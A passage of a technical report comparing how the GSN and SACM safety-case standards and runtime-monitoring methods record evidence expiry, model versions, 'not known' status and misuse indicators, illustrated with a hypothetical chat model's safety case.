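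Otherwise, authors have to rely on careful wording. SCSC asks them to define words such as "timely", "late" and "normal" in verifiable terms, so "recent tests" would need a context such as "Recent means within the past 180 days". Time limits can also affect whether an argument is valid. In one of SCSC's examples, a goal requires a property to hold seven days a week, but the supporting argument covers only Monday to Friday. SCSC rejects that argument as support for the goal, however good the weekday evidence is. People find the mismatch by reading the text, as they would with the chat model's version number.

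SCSC also discourages the "essay in the box", its term for packing several statements into one element. So the chat model's test report needs one box for its date and another for its version. A safety case with 50 such reports could need 100 extra boxes, which would make the diagram harder to read.

### Should GSN carry the dates itself?

Those extra boxes are a good reason to keep GSN simple and store dates and data in software. Hawkins (2025) goes further in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, arguing that better safety cases do not require new notations or tools and that existing notations "provide everything that is needed to create compelling safety cases". He wants to solve confirmation bias, safety cases written after the fact and safety cases treated as paperwork. A date field would not solve any of these problems, and a developer who ignores a written expiry date could also ignore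 a symbol.

SCSC also now discourages GSN's older symbols for a criterion, a constraint and a stakeholder, because authors can replace them with a suitably worded context "without serious loss of meaning". The criterion symbol could have held the feed's threshold, and the stakeholder symbol could have named the person who must act when the feed stops sending data. Under version 3, both would be ordinary text, with little loss for a human reader.

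The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's handbook similarly suggests keeping an argument's history in a separate argument or in a tool that can hide detail. It notes that a finished argument cannot show who reviewed it, when, or how the author dealt with their comments, although auditors often find this information the most valuable. Keeping the record separate is sensible for a diagram people have to read, but the GSN standard does not define what the record must contain, so two developers could keep very different ones.

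The case for putting dates and conditions into the notation starts with the handbook's glossary, which defines a claim as a statement that holds for a certain duration and under stated conditions. The GSN standard's glossary requires only a statement that is true or false. Under the handbook's definition, the test report's expiry date and version number are part of the argument. If they are stored only in one company's software, a regulator who receives the diagram, or opens it in another tool, may see a claim that looks stronger than it is. Some researchers have added symbols for monitors to GSN for the same reason.

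Both sides are partly right, because a fact can be stored in a standard form without appearing in the diagram. A shared data format could hold dates, versions, owners and past statuses in fields that every tool can read, while the diagram showed only what a reader needs at a glance. GSN would then need very few new symbols. The most important would be a mark for "not known", since a reader who sees no mark will assume that the claim still stands.

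## What can SACM say, and what does its 2026 beta add?

SACM is a shared data format, so it is well suited to holding the dates, versions and owners that would clutter a GSN diagram. The current version, 2.3, has standard fields for when a piece of evidence was created but none for how long anyone may rely on it. Version 2.4 would add fields for how long evidence can be relied on, and would let users leave a claim's status open and keep earlier judgements on record. Most of the additions are optional, and a few have gaps that could lead two tools to read the same file differently.

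The details of version 2.4 given here come from drafts that OMG's revision task force attached to its issue list before the beta came out in September 2026. The beta's wording may differ in places.

### What SACM 2.3 records about evidence

In SACM 2.3, an artifact has an optional version and an optional creation date. OMG also defines several elements that an author can link to it:

- Resource: the path or web address where the file is.
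- Event: a dated change in the artifact's life, such as its modification or revocation. OMG intends events to serve as a history log.
- Activity: a piece of work, with a start and an end, that used or produced artifacts.
- Participant: a person, organisation or tool involved in the work.
- Property: a characteristic of the artifact, such as whether a test passed.

The chat model's developer can use these elements to record that a round of testing used version 4.1 and produced the test report. The resource links to the file, and a GSN circle has no such link.

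The version field holds the version of the artifact itself, so on the test report it would distinguish the report's first edition from its second. The model's version number, 4.1, belongs on the separate artifact that represents the model.

SACM 2.3 also lets an author attach conditions more precisely than GSN does. An AssertedContext link can make one claim a precondition of another claim or of a link. In the GSN diagram, assumption A2, "The deployed model is version 4.1", had to be attached to goal G2. Under OMG's definition, an author can instead attach A2 to the AssertedEvidence link between the test report and G2, which is the link that stops holding when the model version changes.

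SACM records counter-evidence with the same kind of link as evidence, but with the link's isCounter flag set to true. The flag works on every kind of link between elements of an argument, so an author can also record that one claim counts against another.

For everything else, SACM 2.3 has two general-purpose tools. A tagged value is a pair, such as "colour: red", that an author can attach to an element. OMG calls it "a simple extension mechanism" for attributes that the standard lacks. An implementation constraint is a requirement that an author can put on a template, and that any element built from the template should satisfy. A company could write a template for test evidence that requires a report less than 180 days old. The report's age would be checked when somebody fills in the template, but OMG does not ask anyone to repeat the check every day afterwards.

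### The chat model in SACM 2.3

SACM 2.3 can record most of the example, but for several facts it standardizes only where they go, and the developer has to define what the entries mean.

| Fact | Where it goes in SACM 2.3 | What is left to private convention |
|---|---|---|
| The report dates from 1 March | Artifact date | Nothing |
| The report file is at a certain address | Resource | Nothing |
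| The testers used version 4.1 | Links from the test activity to the model and the report | The names of the links |
| The report is good for 180 days | Tagged value | Everything |
| The deployed model must be version 4.1 | Claim A2, as a precondition of the evidence link | How to check it |
| The limit is 1 case per 100,000 conversations | Text of claim G3, or a tagged value | How to compare it with the feed |
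| The published bypass works | Evidence link to A1 with isCounter set to true | Nothing |
| A named team must act if the feed stops | Participant | The duty to act |

For example, one developer might record the 180-day limit as the tagged value "validUntil: 28 August", and another might write "shelfLife: 180 days". Any SACM tool can import and display either pair, but only a tool programmed with the developer's private convention will treat it as an expiry date.

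SACM 2.3 has a field for the note that replaces strategy S1. However, when SACM's own diagram symbols show a note joined to an inference, the drawing cannot be converted to data unambiguously, as David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation points out in *SACM 2.4 RTF*, the OMG task force's list of issues. A developer can avoid this problem by entering the argument directly as data.

The four events expose other limits. On 10 May, the developer can add the published bypass as counter-evidence against assumption A1. But each claim in SACM 2.3 has a single label, and none of its six possible values means "in doubt", so A1 stays "assumed" while the developer tries the bypass. If the bypass works, the developer replaces "assumed" with "defeated", and the file no longer shows that A1 was an assumption. The underlying fault is that the list of labels mixes ideas that are independent of each other, as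 Robert Martin of MITRE, a US research organisation, told the task force.

On 1 June, the developer marks A2 as defeated. Software could in principle detect the change first, because the versions of the tested and deployed models are both in standard fields, but it would again need a private convention because SACM has no standard way to mark which artifact is in use. If the developer returns to version 4.1, somebody has to change A2's label back. Events log the history of artifacts, but SACM 2.3 has no equivalent for claims, so nobody could later tell from the file that A2 had been false for a week.

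During the week in July when the feed supplies no figure, nothing in the file changes, because the feed's resource still lists the same address. A developer could store each week's figure as a separate artifact with its own date, and the missing week would leave a gap in the dates. On 28 August, the tagged value is useful only to those who know what it means.

### How validity times work in version 2.4

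In the drafts of version 2.4, any SACM element, such as an artifact, a claim, a link or a whole package, can have a list called validityDuration. Each entry is a Duration, which is a stretch of time. The element is valid during that time unless the author sets the entry's isInvalid flag to true, in which case it is invalid then.

The order of the list matters, because OMG gives earlier entries precedence over later ones. Software that wants to know whether an element is valid at a given moment would therefore work through the list like this:

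1. If the list is empty, treat the element as valid for all time, unless its duration is understood from elsewhere.
2. Otherwise, start at the top and find the first entry that covers the moment.
3. If that entry has isInvalid set to true, the element is invalid. If not, it is valid.

An exception must therefore come before the period it interrupts. If the developer wants to withdraw the test report for two weeks in April while someone investigates a suspected error, the entry marking the report invalid for those two weeks goes first, and the entry marking it valid from 1 March to 28 August goes second. If the order were reversed, the longer entry would apply to every day in April and the exception would have no effect.

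OMG defines two types of Duration. The first, DateTimeDuration, depends on the calendar or the clock and can take three forms. An absolute period has a start date and an end date. A relative period counts from the start or end of another period, for example 180 days from the end of testing. A periodic duration repeats, for example from Monday to Friday every seven days. Periodic durations would let software catch the mismatch in SCSC's example, where an argument that covers only weekdays supports a goal that covers the whole week.

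The developer would do better to store each weekly monitoring figure as its own artifact, valid for perhaps eight days, than to use a periodic entry for the feed. A periodic entry repeats by the calendar whether or not any data arrive. With separate artifacts, when no new figure arrives in July, the last one expires and software can detect that G3 has no current data.

The second type, Mode, covers the time when something is in a particular state. An author can define the state with a term from the vocabulary, such as a phase of development, or with a constraint that software computes, such as OMG's example "when a=6". Mode is SACM's version of a validity condition, treated as a period whose dates nobody has to know in advance. This suits software versions because a developer can replace a version and later bring it back.

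In the chapter on time, OMG doesn't specify the language for writing such a constraint, where software should get the current value of *a*, or how often it should check. Two tools could therefore exchange the text "deployed version = 4.1" even if only one could evaluate it. A condition such as "drivers take notice of the buzzer", from Kelly and McDermid's railway example, could also go into a Mode, but only a person could judge it.

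### The test report's 180 days and version

The test report supports G2 only if the date is between 1 March and 28 August and the deployed model is version 4.1. When the list has two valid entries, satisfying either one is enough for the report to count as valid. An author might naturally use one entry for the dates and another for the version. The report would then wrongly count as valid on 5 June with version 4.2 in use, because the first entry still covers that date.

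To require both, the author has to turn the version condition round and put it first:

| Order | Type | isInvalid | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mode | true | The deployed version is not 4.1 |
| 2 | DateTimeDuration | false | 1 March to 28 August |

Suppose the developer returns to version 4.1 on 8 June and stays with it. The list then gives these results:

| Date | Version in use | First entry that applies | Result |
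|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 4.1 | 2 | Valid |
| 5 June | 4.2 | 1 | Invalid |
| 10 June | 4.1 | 2 | Valid |
| 1 September | 4.1 | None | Presumably invalid |

This improves on GSN, where the developer had to choose between showing a misleading cross and erasing the challenge after the return to version 4.1. Here nobody has to edit anything, provided the software can identify which version is running.

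The last row includes "presumably" because OMG explains what an empty list means but not what happens when a list has entries and none of them applies. If a report's list has one valid period, the sensible reading is that the report is invalid outside it. But if the only entry marks the report invalid for two weeks in April, it makes sense to treat the report as valid for the rest of the year. A toolmaker has to guess the rule in both cases, so it is safest for an author to end the list with an entry that covers all remaining time.

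The list belongs on the AssertedEvidence link from the report to G2, for the same reason A2 did in version 2.3. Attaching it to the artifact would suggest a fault in the report itself and would affect any other claim that cites the report, including historical ones such as "Version 4.1 passed its misuse tests", which is still true in September.

With a relative period, the developer would not have to work out a new end date after each round of tests. The author would set isRelative to true, choose to count from the end of the test activity, and enter 180 with "day" as the unit. But this part of the draft is unfinished. It requires every relative period to refer to another Duration through a field called relativeDuration, which the draft never defines. Toolmakers could each add their own version of the field, which might make their files incompatible, so absolute dates are safer until OMG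 fixes this.

The drafts also change how an author can keep A2 as a precondition. Version 2.3 accepted either a claim or an ArtifactReference at the context end of an AssertedContext link, but the drafts accept only an ArtifactReference. According to OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, an ArtifactReference may now point to any SACM element, so the author can still cite A2 as context through an ArtifactReference that points to it.

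### What happens when validity runs out

OMG does not define how an invalid element affects the elements around it. If the link from the test report to G2 becomes invalid on 1 June, the draft has no rule that changes the status of G2, let alone G1. The draft does have a rule for how being undefeated passes along a link, but it does not connect validity to defeat. A program that follows the draft could therefore report that the evidence link is invalid and that the claim above it still stands.

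It is also unclear what "invalid" means for different elements. For an artifact, it could mean that nobody should rely on the document. For a claim, it could mean that the claim is false, that it has lost its support, or that its author no longer asserts it. The silent feed in July would justify saying that G3 has lost its support, but not that G3 is false.

OMG's worked example, a murder case, comes closest to giving a rule about timing. Bill had a yellow coat during his employment, and someone saw a yellow coat at the crime. OMG writes that the two periods should overlap for the inference against Bill to succeed.

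Overlap is too weak a test for most safety claims, though it makes sense in a murder case, where the crime takes only a moment. A test report valid from March to August overlaps with a claim about the whole year but supports it for only half the year, and weekday evidence overlaps with a claim about all seven days but leaves out weekends. A safety case needs evidence that is valid for the whole time the claim is supposed to hold, or at least when someone relies on the claim.

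A developer can fill the gap with their own rules of reasoning, using an element called Rule in OMG's draft chapter on advanced arguments. For example, the developer could write "a claim whose only evidence link is invalid becomes undetermined". But a Rule contains text, so another company's tool may be unable to apply it.

### A place for "not known"

Version 2.4 splits up the overloaded label from version 2.3. A claim's label would have only three basic values: "asserted", "assumed" and "axiomatic". A separate field, isDefeated, would record whether the claim is defeated, so A1 could be both assumed and defeated. The field would be available on every element of an argument, including links and whole argument packages.

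The field isDefeated can be true, false or empty, and OMG defines empty as "has not been determined yet". This is the "not known" status that GSN lacks. After someone publishes the bypass on 10 May, the developer empties the field for A1 and fills it in again after trying the bypass. In July, the developer can also empty it for G3.

However, the default value is false, so if an author ignores the field, every claim in the argument counts as undefeated. Modelling tools also often leave default values out of exported files to save space. A missing value in such a file could mean either "false" or "not determined", and a tool that imports it as "false" would mark every undetermined claim as undefeated. Toolmakers can avoid this by always writing "false" explicitly, and developers should test that their tools preserve the distinction before relying on it.

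The advanced chapter adds two more fields for recording uncertainty. isTrue records whether a claim is true, and an author can leave it empty for claims that nobody can decide. assertionValue supports other logics, such as one with a third value between true and false. OMG forbids using both fields on the same claim, but either can appear with isDefeated. One developer might therefore record the July gap as an empty isDefeated, another as an empty isTrue and a third as a middle value in assertionValue. isDefeated is the best choice for changing evidence, because its empty state means that a decision is still to come and OMG puts it in the main part of the specification.

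Version 2.4 also has an equivalent of GSN's hollow diamond, called needsDevelopment, which can go on any element, including the feed itself.

### Successive assessments

The drafts also describe a way to keep several judgements of the same safety case. An Assessment is a layer over the argument that records what one assessor would change. OMG treats the author's version as the first assessment. Later assessors can replace elements, and each replacement refers to the element it replaces, so the old one stays on record.

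An assessor can label each change as an addition, a deletion or a modification, or mark an element as unchanged. The assessor deletes something by replacing it with an element called Null, and points out that something is missing by adding a Gap, which contains a description and can refer to elements that would fill it. An assessment can include earlier assessments in an ordered list, and where they conflict, the later judgement overrides the earlier one.

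Each element can also have one of five consistency labels, which OMG based partly on Carmen Cârlan's *Checkable Safety Arguments* (2024):

- "Consistent" means that the replacement is what the safety case needs.
- "Recheck" means that it is consistent for now but that the assessor wants to look at it again.
- "NeedsRevision" means that it needs a change that nobody has made yet.
- "Changed" means that somebody has made the change.
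- "Obsolete" means that the safety case no longer needs the replacement.

In SACM, the last label, "obsolete", applies to a repair that has become unnecessary, not to ageing evidence such as an expired test report. If the developer drafted a new argument about the bypass and then found that version 4.2 blocked the bypass, that argument might be obsolete in OMG's sense.

The chat model's history could look like this:

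| When | What the new assessment contains | Consistency label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | A1 with isDefeated left empty | Recheck |
| After the bypass works | A1 with isDefeated set to true | NeedsRevision |
| 1 June | A gap: "No misuse tests of version 4.2" | None |
| The silent week in July | G3 with isDefeated left empty | Recheck |

The expiry on 28 August needs no assessment because the validity list already covers it. The sequence also removes the ambiguity of GSN's diamond. By itself, the 1 June gap could mean that nobody had ever tested the model, but the previous assessment shows that there was a valid test report.

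Assessments would also expose a developer who keeps raising a threshold. If the developer changed G3's limit from 1 case per 100,000 conversations to 2, the old claim would stay in the earlier assessment, and a reviewer could ask for the reason. This works only if the developer records the change as a replacement, because editing the original claim would leave no record of the change.

An assessment records less than an auditor would want. It has no standard field for the date, the assessor or the reasons, though OMG suggests using its identifier as a key to a database that holds details such as the assessor's name. Another field, defeationMechanism, records whether a decision about defeat came from the assessor's opinion, the logic of the argument or a rule. This helps a reviewer who wants to know whether a person or a program decided that A1 had failed, but the default is "opinion", which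 gives little information about why. "Recheck" also has no deadline or person assigned to do it.

OMG's stated purposes partly explain this. The task force wanted to accommodate experts who disagree and to preserve the mistakes made before a "final" model is published. The safety argument for a deployed AI system has no final model in that sense. A developer can keep adding assessments for years after deployment, but the fields needed for such long use are still missing.

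Toolmakers also need to account for the order of each list. The first entry takes precedence in a list of validity times or rules, but the last takes precedence in a list of assessments. Code written for validity times or rules will therefore select the oldest assessment if reused to read assessments.

### ISO 15026 and the timing elements of SACM 1

OMG added validity times because, it notes, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 lets elements of an argument have durations. MITRE's (2022) diagram of the standard's second part, which covers assurance cases, also includes "limitations" and "conditionality" alongside uncertainty. An author who follows the ISO standard may therefore limit a claim to a certain period, but in SACM 2.3 has to express the limit in words or a tagged value.

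The draft cites the ISO standard without explaining which of its provisions the new fields implement. Its binding references still list the 2011 edition of the standard's second part, and OMG excludes later revisions of dated references. ISO replaced that edition with a second one on 7 November 2022. Anyone checking whether a validity list matches what ISO means by a duration therefore has to choose between the edition SACM formally cites and the current one.

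SACM had timing elements long before version 2.4. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2012), a draft of version 1.0, had a group of timing properties for evidence, including StartTime, EndTime and AtTime. It also had separate elements for the creation, transfer and revocation of evidence, and for its owner. While OMG was merging its two earlier specifications, Emmet (2011) asked in *Incorporate 10.2.5 AtTime (p39) in a coherent way into merged SACM metamodel* how AtTime would fit. The task force called AtTime useful and kept it unchanged.

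The redesign that produced version 2 dropped these timing properties. The base classes in OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2018), which is version 2.0, include tagged values and implementation constraints but nothing for time, and version 2.3 has no dedicated timing elements either. Some of the content remains in simpler forms. An artifact has a creation date, an activity has a start and an end, and an event can record a revocation.

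Version 2.4 therefore restores an idea from the 2012 draft in a broader form. The draft's timing properties belonged to evidence, but a validity list can be attached to any element. This matters for the chat model because its list belongs on a link in the argument.

### What a conforming tool must support

A tool can conform to version 2.4 without supporting validity times. In the drafts, OMG puts validity times and assessments in an informative chapter, which gives toolmakers guidance but does not bind them.

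| Feature | Part of the draft | Must every conforming tool support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact versions and dates | Binding | Yes |
| isDefeated, including the empty state | Binding | Yes |
| validityDuration and Mode | Informative | No |
| Assessments, gaps and consistency labels | Informative | No |
| isTrue, assertionValue and Rule | Informative | No |

In April, *update conformance* (Martin, 2026) reported that the conformance clause did not fully reflect the new metamodel. The resulting draft keeps one mandatory level of conformance for the binding parts of the specification and adds optional levels for the informative features. A toolmaker can claim the levels for validity times and assessments separately.

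The optional level for assessments depends on the one for advanced arguments. An author who records in an assessment that a rule defeated a claim must refer to that rule, but the Rule element belongs to the level for advanced arguments. A tool that supports only assessments would therefore lack an element it needs.

A tool that claims the optional level for validity times only has to be able to import and export files that contain them. OMG does not require it to compare the dates with a clock, evaluate a Mode or warn anyone that evidence has expired. This is normal for a data exchange standard, but a regulator who reads "supports SACM validity times" in a brochure could easily expect more.

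Toolmakers also need to check whether the binding metamodel file includes the new elements for time. OMG's page for the beta lists that file and an informative file that adapts SACM to UML, but no separate metamodel file for the informative chapter. If the binding file includes the time elements, their optional status will confuse people. If it doesn't, each toolmaker may have to enter them by hand from the text and could handle the missing relativeDuration field differently.

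The greatest practical risk is that validity times are lost without the reader knowing. Suppose the developer sends the chat model's safety case to a regulator whose tool supports only the mandatory level. The conformance clause does not require that tool to keep the validity list or to display a warning when it drops the list. The regulator could then see a test report dated 1 March supporting G2, with no sign that the support ended on 1 June. Until tools commonly handle validity times, a developer should also write the date and version limits into the text of the claims, where every tool will show them.

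Making the feature optional makes sense because many safety cases concern equipment that hardly changes, and toolmakers serving that market have little reason to implement it. If OMG made every informative feature mandatory, fewer companies might adopt the standard. But a developer and a regulator can exchange safety cases only if their tools support the same features, so a regulator of AI systems would have to specify which optional levels it expects.

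A developer who needs to start now can use version 2.3 with private conventions chosen to match version 2.4. Version 2.4 keeps tagged values but renames them NamedValue, so later conversion will be fairly simple if the developer calls them "validityDuration" and "isInvalid" today and writes dates in the ISO 8601 format that version 2.4 adopts. Other companies' tools still won't be able to interpret the values, but the developer's own software can already use them to flag the test report on 1 June instead of 28 August.

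## How can monitoring data be tied to a claim?

Software can check an expiry date against a calendar, but a monitoring figure means little until someone decides how to interpret it. Suppose the chat model's feed usually shows 8 confirmed cases of serious misuse a week, but one week it shows 12. The developer needs to know which claim the figure affects, whether 12 is too many, and who should act. GSN and SACM 2.3 have no standard fields for recording those decisions.

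Engineers have proposed several ways to record the links between monitoring data and claims, mostly for vehicles and aircraft. Some engineers attach a threshold to a claim, or connect measurements to a model of how accidents happen. Others work out in advance what could challenge each claim, or add new elements to the notation used for the safety argument. Most of the published examples are illustrations or simulations, so they show how a link would work but give little evidence that it improves safety.

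### Safety performance indicators

UL, a US safety organisation, publishes UL 4600, a safety standard for products that move without human control. UL's *Intent and key principles* lists self-driving cars, mining vehicles and lightweight drones among these products. The standard requires developers to use safety performance indicators to check that the safety case stays valid.

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric and a threshold that together test a claim in the safety case. The metric must be measured, not derived from theory. The threshold is needed because a figure such as "camera 1 misses 1% of objects" could be acceptable or unacceptable, depending on what the other sensors catch. The link to a claim distinguishes SPIs from ordinary performance metrics. Passengers like smooth cornering,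 for example, but a measure of smoothness is an SPI only if a claim in the safety case depends on it.

Koopman and Kane call it a violation when the metric is on the wrong side of the threshold, and they then treat the claim as false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false without a violation, because an indicator detects only some of the ways the claim can fail. In the chat model, claim G3 is about confirmed misuse, so the feed tests it directly. The top claim, G1, is about all serious misuse, so if reviewers overlook half the cases, the feed can stay below its threshold while G1 is false.

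An indicator also differs from a safety monitor that stops a vehicle. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km. When a car has such an incident, it may be the one the budget allows or part of a worrying trend, and only the whole fleet's records can show which. The individual car often can't do anything useful in response.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as pedestrians missed by a single sensor. UL 4600 does not let developers rely on lagging indicators alone. The chat model's feed is a lagging indicator, and it looks normal on the day someone publishes the bypass. The developer could add a leading indicator that counts attempts to use published bypasses, whether or not they succeed.

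Two more provisions of UL 4600 would help with the switch to version 4.2. Developers must record which product configuration each set of indicator data comes from, and consider whether a software update calls for new indicators. If the chat model's developer did this, nobody could present May's low misuse figures as evidence about the version released in June.

UL 4600 contains many examples of indicators but often leaves unstated why monitoring them should keep a system safe. Ratiu and colleagues wrote out that reasoning as a GSN argument with three main parts:

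- **Definition:** the indicators cover the important parts of the safety case, and the leading ones give enough warning to prevent losses.
- **Collection and analysis:** violations reach the safety team reliably, and the team finds their causes in time.
- **Response:** the developer updates the safety case, the way people operate the system, or the system itself.

Ratiu and colleagues then challenged their own argument, noting that a large safety case may have too many claims for every branch to get an indicator, that engineers may not find the cause of a violation, and that the response may come too late. Attaching a threshold to a claim therefore provides only part of the protection. They describe the argument as initial work and have not yet validated it.

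UL states that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable levels of risk. The developer therefore chooses the threshold for each indicator, and could meet the requirement to have an indicator by setting a threshold so lenient that the system would never cross it.

### Connecting measurements to accident risk

Thresholds are easier to justify when they come from a model of how accidents happen. Denney and Pai linked thresholds to such a model because a crossed threshold suggests which part of a safety argument has failed but leaves unclear how much more dangerous the system has become.

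They were mainly concerned with practical drift, the gradual relaxing of safeguards in operation. They compare it to drivers exceeding the speed limit to keep up with traffic on a fast road. Most trips end safely, so the habit looks harmless even though the risk is higher. Several small relaxations can add up before an accident reveals them.

The example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. A bow-tie diagram shows how the accident to avoid, running off the side of the runway, could happen at dusk in the wet. Something obscures the centreline markings, the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, and it then leaves the runway. One barrier, perception failover, disengages the neural network when it can no longer be trusted. Another, emergency braking, is used if the aircraft has already strayed too far.

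Denney and Pai attach indicators to the events and barriers in this diagram and to the claims and assumptions in the GSN argument. Each indicator has a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation the count covers. An example is "no more than 1 runway overrun in 1 million taxi operations".

They estimate how reliable a barrier is by combining test results with results from service. If it worked *s* times and failed *f* times in tests, they describe the unknown probability *p* that it will work next time with a beta distribution, a curve that gives the plausibility of each possible value of *p*:

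p ~ Beta(s, f), with mean s / (s + f).

If the barrier then works *y* times and fails *x* times in service, Bayes' theorem gives

p ~ Beta(s + y, f + x), with mean (s + y) / (s + f + y + x).

In the example, perception failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so the first estimate is 0.75. To set the threshold, Denney and Pai add one standard deviation, about 0.075, and get 0.825. They turn this into a limit of 2 failures in 10 taxi operations. That limit is slightly looser than the calculated threshold, since 8 successes in 10 is 0.80.

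Suppose operators now let the aircraft stray further before disengaging the neural network, because this clears the runway sooner. In the next 10 operations, the barrier fails 4 times by its original definition. Denney and Pai insist on keeping that definition. If operators changed it to match the new practice, they would record fewer failures and the drift would disappear from the data.

| Estimated probability | Before | After 10 operations |
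|---|---|---|
| Perception failover works | 0.75 | 0.714 |
| Something obscures the markings | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| Aircraft runs off the runway in these conditions | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ |

The risk ratio is the new accident probability divided by the approved one, 2.39 / 1.60, or about 1.49. The accident stays in the "low" category of the risk matrix used in aviation, so an operator who looked only at the category would miss an increase of almost 50%. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability rises to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 15 times the approved level and over the safety target, even though no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai suggest plotting the ratio over time and using its slope to indicate drift.

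Because the method adds new results to old ones, a long good record hides a recent problem, which matters for systems that change suddenly. If the chat model had 8 cases a week for 50 weeks and then 24 in one week, the pooled average would rise only from 8 to 8.3. A developer who uses this method should compare recent data with older data before combining them, and start again after a major update.

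The example also shows how easily a count can overstate a barrier's reliability. Denney and Pai treat all 10 taxi operations as tests of perception failover and count 6 successes, but elsewhere in the calculation they assume that the markings were obscured only 4 times. If nothing else called for the barrier, it failed every time it was needed, and the estimate should be 24/36, or 0.67. The equivalent mistake for the chat model would be to count every harmless conversation as a success for the safeguards.

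Denney and Pai present their numbers as illustrations, and the approved accident probability is above the one-in-a-million target they use earlier. Their prototype in AdvoCATE, their safety case tool, imports live data and marks each indicator green or red. It uses only the average of each estimate, so the accident probability does not yet reflect the uncertainty in those estimates.

An accident model for the chat model would need probabilities for events such as "a user finds a working bypass" and "the filter fails to block the answer". The developer could measure some of these probabilities, but one published bypass can make many safeguards fail at once, so the risk ratio would be misleading if the accident model treated those failures as independent.

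### Asking what could challenge each claim

A developer who starts with the data already available may never measure what matters most. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy start instead from the events that could defeat each element of the safety case, as they did for the self-driving car. They record these in what they call an operational dialectic argument, a GSN diagram of the challenges that could arise in service. The developer takes each event through three steps:

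1. Write it as a challenge claim.
2. Identify the counter-evidence that would support the challenge.
3. Define what to monitor, how to judge it, and the trigger at which it counts as counter-evidence.

For instance, the self-driving car's safety case claims that the platform used for testing represents the real car. This may not hold if someone has changed the car since deployment. Vehicle change reports would show such changes, so the operator must collect them, look for changes that could affect the software, and treat any notice of a modification as a trigger for reviewing the claim.

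The challenges are all hypothetical at first, but Hawkins and Ryan Conmy draw them with the same dashed arrows that GSN uses for real objections. A developer should therefore keep this diagram separate from the live safety case, so that readers don't think somebody has already found a problem.

Applied to the chat model's claim G3, "Confirmed serious misuse is at or below 1 case per 100,000 conversations", the method could give these invented results:

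| Possible challenge | What to monitor | How to judge it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse has risen | Confirmed cases | Cases per 100,000 conversations each week | More than 1 |
| The feed has stopped | Arrival of the weekly figure | Days since the last figure | More than 8 |
| Reviewers have fallen behind | Conversations awaiting review | Age of the oldest one | More than 7 days |
| Reviewers use a narrower definition of serious misuse | Changes to their instructions | Effect on which cases they count | Any such change |

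The original feed covers only the first row. The other rows describe ways the reported rate could look good while the claim had lost its support. The third and fourth are especially useful because both would lower the number of confirmed cases, which someone could mistake for an improvement.

When the data reach a trigger, the developer assesses the impact on every part of the argument that depends on it, then either documents a rebuttal or acts. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would accept a rebuttal if, for example, other sensors made up for the one that performed badly. They would also consider a rebuttal that unusual conditions caused the problem and are unlikely to return. Reviewers should be suspicious of this second kind, since a developer can describe almost any period of poor performance as unusual.

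If there is no good rebuttal, the developer might restrict how people use the system while looking for a solution. The top claim of the safety case must then state the restriction. For the chat model, that claim might temporarily cover only users with verified accounts, and the developer would have to block everyone else for the claim to match the service.

Engineers can only list challenges they can foresee. An indicator on a high-level claim is a useful backup because it can show that the claim has failed even if nobody predicted the cause. The specific monitors then help engineers explain the failure, so the two methods work well together. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrated their method on a simplified example and planned case studies by independent engineers.

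### D-Case's monitoring nodes

The drawback of listing monitors in a separate table is that the safety argument looks the same whatever the readings are. Japan's DEOS project, which worked on dependable operating systems, put the measurements into the diagram. *Consensus Building and In-operation Assurance for Service Dependability* (Matsuno and Yamamoto, 2012) describes the result, D-Case, which adds a monitoring node to GSN. This node is a special kind of solution node, used for evidence that becomes available while the system is running.

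The system's stakeholders, such as its operators and users, agree on an "in-operation range" for each measurement and on what should happen if the measurement leaves that range. In one example, a program restricts a task if it uses more than 50% of a computer's processing capacity. People can fill in a different task, resource or limit, and the software generates the code for the monitor and the response.

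This system can run only responses that people have agreed on and stored in a D-Case. That avoids improvised decisions during an emergency, but a prepared response may not suit an unexpected problem. If it fails, people have to revise the requirements.

The project demonstrated the idea on a web server at a trade show in Yokohama in 2011. When the server received more than 2,500 requests a minute, the monitoring node and the goal it supported turned red, and the parts of the diagram about the response turned yellow. Operators could see the problem and the system's response in one picture. This showed that monitoring data could be linked to a claim, but web traffic is much easier to measure than misuse.

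A later web tool added several of the seven needs. In Japan Science and Technology Agency's *D-Case Weaver Specification* (2014), a node can have:

- a web address that leads to supporting material
- a "Valid Until" date
- the name and email address of a responsible person
- a script to run, with its settings.

The tool regularly asks a server for the status of each monitored goal. The server replies "normal", "running" or "error", and the tool colours the goal white, yellow or red. The specification gave toolmakers a data link, a validity period and a response with an owner 12 years before the SACM 2.4 beta. But these fields belong to one tool's file format, so another company's GSN tool may ignore them.

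The list of statuses also does not include "not known", so for the week in July when no data arrived, the chat model's developer would have to choose between "normal" and "error". Adding it as a fourth status would solve the problem, provided the software selected it automatically when the data stopped.

DEOS researchers also tried revising assurance cases for Aspen, a real education service. *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation* reports that several groups with competing interests checked each other's arguments in place of a regulator, and that frequent revision helped them share problems across stages of the service's life. This supports keeping the argument up to date, but it does not show whether monitoring nodes detect problems sooner than an ordinary dashboard.

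### Safety contracts for failure rates

D-Case's users have to agree on a range, but a fault tree can sometimes supply one for hardware. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat calculate how far a component's failure rate can rise before the whole system misses its safety target. They store this limit in a safety contract, which records a guarantee and the assumptions behind it.

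The calculation starts with each component's assumed rate of dangerous failures, λ, often from a handbook or manufacturer. The probability that the component fails within time *t* is

q = 1 − e^(−λt).

A minimal cut set is a combination of faults that is just enough to cause the hazard. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its faults, and the sum of these products over all minimal cut sets gives an approximate upper limit on the probability of the hazard.

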